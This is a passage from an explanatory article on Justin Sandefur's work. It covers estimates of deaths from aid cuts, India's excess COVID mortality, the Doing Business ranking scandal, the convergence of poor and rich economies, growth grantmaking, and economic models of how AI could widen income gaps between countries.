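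Other researchers have produced similar estimates. In *Foreign aid from the United States saved millions of lives each year*, Our World in Data (2025) estimated about three million lives saved a year and considered two or four million plausible. This estimate drew on Kenny and Sandefur's work, so it is only a partial check on theirs. A separate study in the Lancet, described by UCLA, estimated that USAID programmes prevented 91 million deaths between 2001 and 2021, or about 4.3 million a year. It projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the cuts continued, with a range of 8 to 19 million according to Michigan Public (2025).

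A later projection, covered in Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end*, included a severe scenario with 5.4 million deaths among children under five. The same article reported that CGD expected 1.6 million deaths a year, but 1.6 million was the top of Kenny and Sandefur's range.

### India's uncounted pandemic deaths

Sandefur had already tried to estimate deaths using poor data during the COVID-19 pandemic. By the end of June 2021, India had officially recorded 400,000 COVID deaths. In *Three New Estimates of India's All-Cause Excess Mortality during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Anand, Sandefur and Subramanian (2021) estimated that between 3.4 and 4.9 million more people had died than in normal times. This excess mortality includes deaths from any cause, such as a heart attack in a city whose hospitals were full.

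Their lowest estimate used death registrations from seven states with about half of India's population. The main difficulty was that many deaths go unregistered even in normal years. By one comparison, 48 percent of deaths in Bihar do. If only half of all deaths are registered, a rise in registered deaths from 5 to 7 means a true increase of 4. The authors assumed that the registered share stayed constant during the pandemic. If the states had instead begun to register every death, the national excess would have been 1.1 million, though the authors thought this unlikely.

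A second estimate started from blood tests for antibodies, which suggested that about two-thirds of Indians over the age of ten had been infected. The authors applied death rates by age from international studies, adjusted for India's younger population:

about 750 million infections × 0.54% ≈ 4 million deaths

This method does not use India's death records, but it assumes that an infected Indian faced the same risk of dying as an infected person of the same age elsewhere. It also counts only deaths from COVID.

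The highest figure, 4.9 million, came from a private survey that regularly interviewed about 177,000 households and recorded who had died. Oddly, the survey's death rate had jumped in 2019, before the pandemic. Anand and colleagues used that high rate as their most cautious baseline. Measured against the average since 2015, the same survey would imply roughly 9 million excess deaths, which is more a sign of problems with the survey than a measure of the pandemic's toll. The response rate had also dropped from above 80 percent to about 60 percent.

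The three estimates differ less in their totals than in their details. The household survey placed more than two-thirds of the deaths in the first wave, while the antibody method placed most of them in the second. The authors did not favour any one estimate, and their firmest conclusion was that the toll was probably about ten times the official count.

The Indian government rejected estimates of this kind. Its health ministry argued in July 2021 that the country's registration system was unlikely to miss deaths on such a scale. The pre-pandemic gaps in registration in Bihar and Uttar Pradesh make the ministry's argument hard to accept. The government also objected in 2022 when the World Health Organization used a statistical model to estimate 4.7 million excess deaths in India during 2020 and 2021.

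Independent studies of the same sources produced similar results. *All-Cause Mortality During SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in India* used the household survey and estimated 3.36 million excess deaths up to April 2021, with an interval from 2.08 to 4.63 million. In *Estimates of pandemic excess mortality in India based on civil registration data*, Banaji and Gupta extended the registration method to twelve states with about 60 percent of the population, so they had to extrapolate to less of the country.

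### The Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 countries on how easily a firm could do things such as register property and pay taxes. Governments wanted to rise in the ranking, and Rwanda had an office devoted to it. As with the school and vaccine figures that Sandefur had studied in Africa, improving the number brought rewards whether or not anything else improved.

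In January 2018 Paul Romer, the World Bank's chief economist, told the Wall Street Journal that changes in method had hurt Chile's ranking under its socialist president, Michelle Bachelet. He hinted at political motives, withdrew the suggestion and soon resigned. In *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, Sandefur and Wadhwa recalculated the rankings using the same indicators and countries throughout. This mostly removed Chile's fall under Bachelet, its rise under her conservative successor and its second fall when she returned. They doubted there had been a plot, but said the index measured the burdens of regulation but not its benefits.

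India was the more prominent case, because Prime Minister Narendra Modi had celebrated its rise from 130th to 100th in one year. This time Sandefur and Wadhwa kept the new indicators and adjusted for each change of method. For example, India's 2014 score for access to credit was 81.25 under the old rules and 65 under the new ones, so they multiplied its later credit scores by 1.25. In *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018), they first reported a rise of 7 places, then corrected it to 5 after a reader found a coding error. Despite the title, they attributed India's movements more to new countries entering the sample than to the changes in method.

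Shanta Devarajan, a senior World Bank economist, replied in *Wrong criticisms of Doing Business* that the new indicators were improvements and that India had carried out eight reforms in a year. He noted that a ranking always depends on the competitors, just as Usain Bolt wins a race only against the runners in it. His best point was that the index had added only one country in four years, Somalia, which came last and so could not have raised India's rank.

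Sandefur accepted that India had reformed, but he found a simpler problem in the World Bank's data. In his answer for the Center for Global Development, he showed that the Bank had revised India's 2017 score from 55.27 to 56.05 out of 100. The revised score would have ranked India 123rd that year instead of 130th, so 7 of the 30 places India gained came from comparing new figures with outdated ones. The ranks also meant little, since a change of less than one point could move a country seven places.

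Sandefur wrote at the time that he had seen no direct evidence of malicious intent. In 2020 the World Bank's auditors found deliberate manipulation in the 2018 and 2020 reports, though not of Chile's or India's scores. Nine of the fifteen staff on the index said they had been pressured to alter data, and eight had complied. The changes helped China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and hurt Azerbaijan.

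The World Bank suspended the index and appointed six outside economists, including Sandefur, to review its methods. Their report, *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), recommended ending the country rankings and surveying real firms. The index relied on experts, mostly lawyers, who described what the rules would require of an imaginary company. The experts' estimates of how long it took to start a business were almost uncorrelated across countries with what owners reported. The panel also wanted the World Bank to stop selling governments advice on raising their scores, which China and Saudi Arabia had both bought.

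The panel submitted its report on 1 September 2021, proposing to overhaul the index and keep collecting the data. On 16 September the World Bank (2021) announced that it was ending Doing Business. It released an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale the same day and the panel's report four days later, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. WilmerHale described pressure from the office of Jim Kim, then the World Bank's president, to change the method in China's favour. It also criticised Kristalina Georgieva, then the World Bank's chief executive. She rejected its findings about her in a statement quoted in Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*.

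The World Bank soon began planning a replacement. Its draft followed the panel's advice to give a more balanced picture of public and private interests, according to Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank's Doing Business Index* (2022).

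## Economic growth, grantmaking and AI

Governments cared about the Doing Business rankings partly because they expected a better business climate to bring investment and growth. While the World Bank was still publishing the index, Sandefur was working on the more basic question of whether poor countries were catching up with rich ones.

### Testing for convergence

Unconditional convergence is the tendency of poorer countries to grow faster than richer ones on average, without adjusting for policies or institutions. One reason to expect it is diminishing returns. A farm's first tractor adds more to the harvest than its tenth, so investment should earn more where machines are scarce. Robert Solow built this idea into his 1956 model of growth. Strictly, the model implies only that each country approaches an income level that depends on its own saving rate and population growth, so a country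 that saves little can stay poor.

The standard test compares countries' growth with their starting incomes:

growth in income per person = α + β × log(starting income per person) + error

If β is negative, poorer countries grew faster. If it were −0.5 percentage points, a country with a tenth of another's income would grow about 1.2 points a year faster and would take about 70 years to reach a fifth of the other's income. The test gives India no more weight than Togo, so it is a poor guide to inequality between people.

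Economists who ran this test in the 1990s found no convergence since 1960. Pritchett, who later wrote about external validity with Sandefur, calculated in 1997 that the ratio of incomes between the richest and poorest countries had risen fivefold between 1870 and 1990. Theorists responded with models in which poor countries could stay poor.

In a 2018 post for the Center for Global Development, Sandefur, Dev Patel and Arvind Subramanian, a former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, argued that economists had missed a shift toward convergence, in which poorer countries grow faster than richer ones. They measured each country's growth from a given starting year to the present, then repeated the exercise for later starting years. They found weak convergence from around 1990 and strong convergence over the following two decades. They developed the argument in a 2021 paper, *The New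 Era of Unconditional Convergence*.

Michael Kremer and two co-authors similarly found, in *Converging to Convergence*, a trend towards convergence from 1990 and actual convergence from 2000. They attributed this to faster growth in poorer countries and slower growth in the richest. Policies, institutions and education had also become more alike across countries, which gave some reason to think poorer countries would keep catching up.

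### Why the catching-up stopped

In *We Were Wrong About Convergence* (2026), Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian reported that the trend toward convergence had reversed. They published the post on ChatGDP, the newsletter on growth in poor countries that Sandefur started in late 2025. On Bluesky, Sandefur explained that the facts had changed since their earlier paper, and that others had noticed first. But he and his co-authors felt they should write about the reversal because they had promoted the original trend.

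More encouragingly, he also reported that about 70 percent of low- and middle-income countries were still growing faster than the G7, the group of large rich democracies, although that share was falling fast. Both findings can be true if middle-income countries grow quickly while the poorest stagnate and fall further behind.

The three authors suggested two deeper causes, the end of "hyperglobalization" (the period of very fast growth in world trade) and a broader retreat from liberalism. Sandefur described this part of the post as speculation.

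The writer David Oks argued instead that the whole episode was a mirage created by China's demand for raw materials, according to *Is GDP a kind of factory*, a draft essay on the forum LessWrong. China's building boom raised incomes in countries that sold it copper, soybeans, iron and oil, and their growth collapsed when Chinese demand slowed in the mid-2010s. *Explaining catch-up growth with China and commodities* (2016), a post on Andrew Batson's blog, had already made a similar argument. It noted that catch-up growth had faded sharply within a couple of years. World growth and trade were weak in that period but had not suddenly worsened, whereas commodity prices had fallen steeply, which made them the likelier cause.

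The 2018 test measured growth from each starting year to the present, so an estimate that starts in 1990 includes the commodity boom. This weakens an obvious objection to Oks, that convergence seems to have begun in the 1990s, before the boom. Kremer and his co-authors still found convergence when they dropped major mineral exporters, but they dropped only countries where natural resources had at some point made up at least 75 percent of GDP. That rule leaves in most of the countries Oks had in mind. A better test would be whether poor countries that sold few raw materials also caught up.

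The two explanations overlap because China bought its copper and soybeans through the open trading system whose decline Sandefur and his co-authors blamed. But the explanations differ on what could restart convergence. If Oks is right, more open trade would not be enough without another large buyer of raw materials. India is the obvious candidate, but much of its growth has been in services, which need less copper and iron.

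### The Global Growth Fund

Since 2025, Sandefur has worked to find ways for a private donor to speed up economic growth. Coefficient Giving's fund and its partner, the Livelihood Impact Fund, have promised at least $40 million over three years, according to the *Global Growth* web page. The money pays for policy research and advice in low- and middle-income countries, and for related advocacy in rich ones. The fund is exploring export manufacturing, access to energy, sovereign debt relief, transparency in mining and oil, and wider trade and investment links. It looks for grantees in poor countries who know both economics and local politics.

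Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, set out its reasoning before it hired Sandefur. It had doubted that a donor of its size could affect growth, but changed its mind after two years of research and two trial grants. The average World Bank project in 2022 cost about $90 million, more than twice the fund's minimum budget, and took 19 months to approve. Open Philanthropy could approve a small grant in about a month. It planned to make many grants that would probably fail, hoping a few would succeed on a large scale, an approach it calls hits-based giving. Cheney (2025) reported in the Devex article *As aid shrinks, top philanthropies test new ways to spur economic growth* that the strategy was only then becoming clear, a year after the announcement.

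In 2023, two years before Sandefur joined, one of the trial grants provided $500,000 so that his co-author Subramanian could take leave from his university and work with a research team to advise Tamil Nadu, an Indian state of 76 million people. The state then adopted two of the team's proposals for its electricity sector, which were to separate generation from distribution and to separate coal and other thermal power from renewables. Open Philanthropy expected these changes to make energy cheaper and increase investment, and in 2024 it paid to extend the work to Punjab.

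Such a donor can accept a high failure rate. In its internal accounting, Coefficient Giving values a 1 percent rise in one person's income for one year at $500, and a life saved at about $3.3 million. On that scale, raising incomes across Tamil Nadu by 1 percent for one year is worth about 11,500 lives. The same $500,000 would save about 129 lives if spent on HIV treatment, at the $3,883 per death averted that Kenny and Sandefur estimated. The advice would therefore need only a one-in-ninety chance of producing the 1 percent gain to do as much good on average.

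Nobody can tell whether the real chance was one in ninety or one in nine thousand. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it might never know whether its grantees had affected growth. It proposed to track intermediate results, such as new laws or meetings with officials, but warned that a meeting may change nothing and a government may never carry out a law. Sandefur's research on Kenyan enrolment adds another reason for caution, since grantees will hold more meetings if they know their funding depends on the number.

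### Export discipline

Sandefur's first ChatGDP post was about what was replacing traditional aid in Washington. Summarizing it on Bluesky, he welcomed the new interest in economic growth but complained that it had become a fixation on private finance. USAID had closed, while the US International Development Finance Corporation, which backs private investment overseas and prefers American firms, was expanding. At the World Bank, private-sector deals were on course to overtake lending to governments within a few years.

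Sandefur argued that these subsidies lacked export discipline. Under this approach, governments in South Korea and elsewhere in East Asia gave firms in new industries cheap credit and protection but expected them to sell abroad, and withdrew support from those that could not. A firm with political connections might do well at home with a bad product, but foreign customers would not buy it. A subsidised investment in a hotel or toll road can repay its investors without passing any such test. He did not object to investors making money, but he thought development finance also had to "help poor countries make stuff".

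He made a similar argument before a debate at the American Economic Association's meeting in January 2026. He wrote that health aid saves millions of lives, whereas aid for growth is "tantalizing but much harder", and that enthusiasm for subsidising private enterprise far exceeded the evidence for it.

Export figures are harder to manipulate than most official statistics, but exports can also fall for reasons outside firms' control. Sandefur and Subramanian estimated in 2024 that an American law giving African goods duty-free access had raised eligible countries' clothing exports by 1.3 percent of GDP a year between 2001 and 2005. The gain then fell to 0.45 percent a year as Chinese competition grew. Lesotho was one of the law's biggest successes until American tariffs rose in 2025. Sandefur shared reporting that Lesotho's factories had closed and that people who had earned $7 a day in them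 were now earning $1 a day as street hawkers. Automation poses a longer-term problem. The economists Dani Rodrik and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2024 that it may have ended export manufacturing as a route to broad-based growth. Open Philanthropy cited their argument in its plan but thought African factories might still have time to grow before rich countries automated production and brought it home.

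### AI and the income gap

Sandefur appears to have written little about AI under his own name. Rafael Latham-Proença, a colleague who makes growth grants at Coefficient Giving, wrote the two detailed essays on the subject in Sandefur's newsletter. Sandefur commented on a draft of the first, but that does not mean he agrees with it.

That essay, Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), also appeared on ChatGDP. It begins with the Industrial Revolution, which reached Britain first and Mali slowly. As a result, income per person in Mali, which was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800, is about a twenty-fifth today. Latham-Proença expects a similar divergence if AI greatly accelerates growth in the leading economies, among which he includes China.

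His argument depends on the adoption lag, the number of years by which a poorer country trails the leading economies in putting a technology to productive use. Growth depends on machines doing paid work, so having ChatGPT on a phone is not enough. In his hypothetical example, a robot costs $50,000 a year to run. An employer in Seattle would save $15,000 a year by using it to replace a worker paid $65,000, but an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, would lose $48,000 by replacing a worker paid $2,000. Poor countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity. More of their output comes from farming and mining, while today's AI is best at office work.

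The model treats an economy as a large set of tasks, each done by people or machines:

Y = (K/f)^f × (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here Y is output, K is machines, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines do. As f rises, a shortage of workers holds back production less, and the economy can grow by using machines to make more machines. In the central case, f rises along an S-shaped curve to 100 percent over 15 years, after which the economy grows by 18 percent a year. Poor countries follow the same curve ten years later.

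Latham-Proença based the ten-year figure on work by the economists Comin and Mestieri, who traced 25 technologies across 139 countries. Poor countries got the internet about six years later than rich ones, and computers and mobile phones six to eight years later. But the gap in how intensively countries used a technology had widened over time. Smartphones, which are much cheaper than industrial robots, took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

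After 25 years, average income in developing countries outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. Incomes in poor countries still grow quickly in the model, but the ratio between rich and poor countries increases about fivefold, so a country that started 25 times poorer than Britain would end up about 125 times poorer.

The fivefold figure is easy to reproduce. By the end of the period, the poorer countries have had ten fewer years of growth at the new rate and ten more at the old one. If the old rate is about 2 percent:

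income without the lag ÷ income with the lag ≈ e^(10 × (0.18 − 0.02)) ≈ 5

The length of the takeoff affects when the gap opens but not how wide it becomes, which depends only on the lag and the final growth rate. The table applies the same formula to other values and gives poor countries' income as a percentage of what it would be without a lag.

| Final growth rate | 6-year lag | 10-year lag | 15-year lag |
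|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84 | 74 | 64 |
| 10% | 62 | 45 | 30 |
| 18% | 38 | 20 | 9 |

Latham-Proença estimated that shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion, or as much as saving 115 million lives. The estimate is this large mainly because of the 18 percent figure, which he took from a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh on full automation. In one forecasting exercise, AI experts expected growth of only about 5 percent in 2050 even if AI advanced rapidly. Latham-Proença replied that those forecasters allowed for regulation and other bottlenecks, whereas he was asking what would follow from full automation. That is a fair defence of the model, but it makes the essay's estimate only as likely as full automation itself.

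The central case also requires robots that can do nearly all physical work, from cooking to construction. Latham-Proença conceded that his main point would matter much less without them. In that case, AI would automate only office work, and poor countries, with their many young workers, could specialise in exporting physical goods.

Rasmus Andersen, who writes about AI and growth, objected that a fixed lag is too optimistic. Much of the world still lacks reliable electricity generations after its invention, so poor countries have often failed to adopt a technology fully. The few that caught up began with cheap labour, which robots would make less valuable. Latham-Proença agreed that poor countries might never automate fully, but replied that this would widen the gap and strengthen his case for helping them adopt faster.

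More hopefully, AI might shorten the lag by supplying scarce expertise, such as chemical engineering in Nigeria. Latham-Proença doubted that this would outweigh the cost of machines. Research that Sandefur shared on Bluesky gives the idea some support. It found that poor countries have few large, labour-intensive firms partly because such firms need many white-collar workers, who are scarce there. If AI can do part of that work, more firms might grow large enough to export.

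In October 2026 Latham-Proença turned to policy with *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*. He advised poor countries to help their firms acquire as many AI-run machines as possible by finding and removing whatever stops each firm from investing. He expected this to be hard, because investors would send their money to the fast-growing rich countries and push up borrowing costs elsewhere. He cited the economists Moll and Imas, who consider double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years "extremely unlikely" and think 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable guess. He thought even 4 to 5 percent growth would make catching up very important.

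The October essay is in some tension with Sandefur's first post. Latham-Proença wrote that growth through labour-intensive exports would probably stop working for most countries, because robots in rich countries would undercut cheap labour. He still valued exports because foreign buyers push firms to improve, which is also the appeal of export discipline. Exports also earn the dollars that firms need to buy foreign machines. If both men are right, poor countries will need exports just as cheap labour stops being a reliable way to win them.

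In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026), a former development economist who now works on AI safety, agreed that machines would become the main source of growth and that paying for them would be the biggest obstacle. Tadepalli also dismissed call centres and other service exports as a path out of poverty. Hanney and Kim (2026), in *Tomorrow's AI Won't Meet Today's World*, were more cautious about such forecasts. They asked how much evidence there was that AI had begun to displace workers in developing countries, and argued that predictions should account for how workers, firms and governments adapt.
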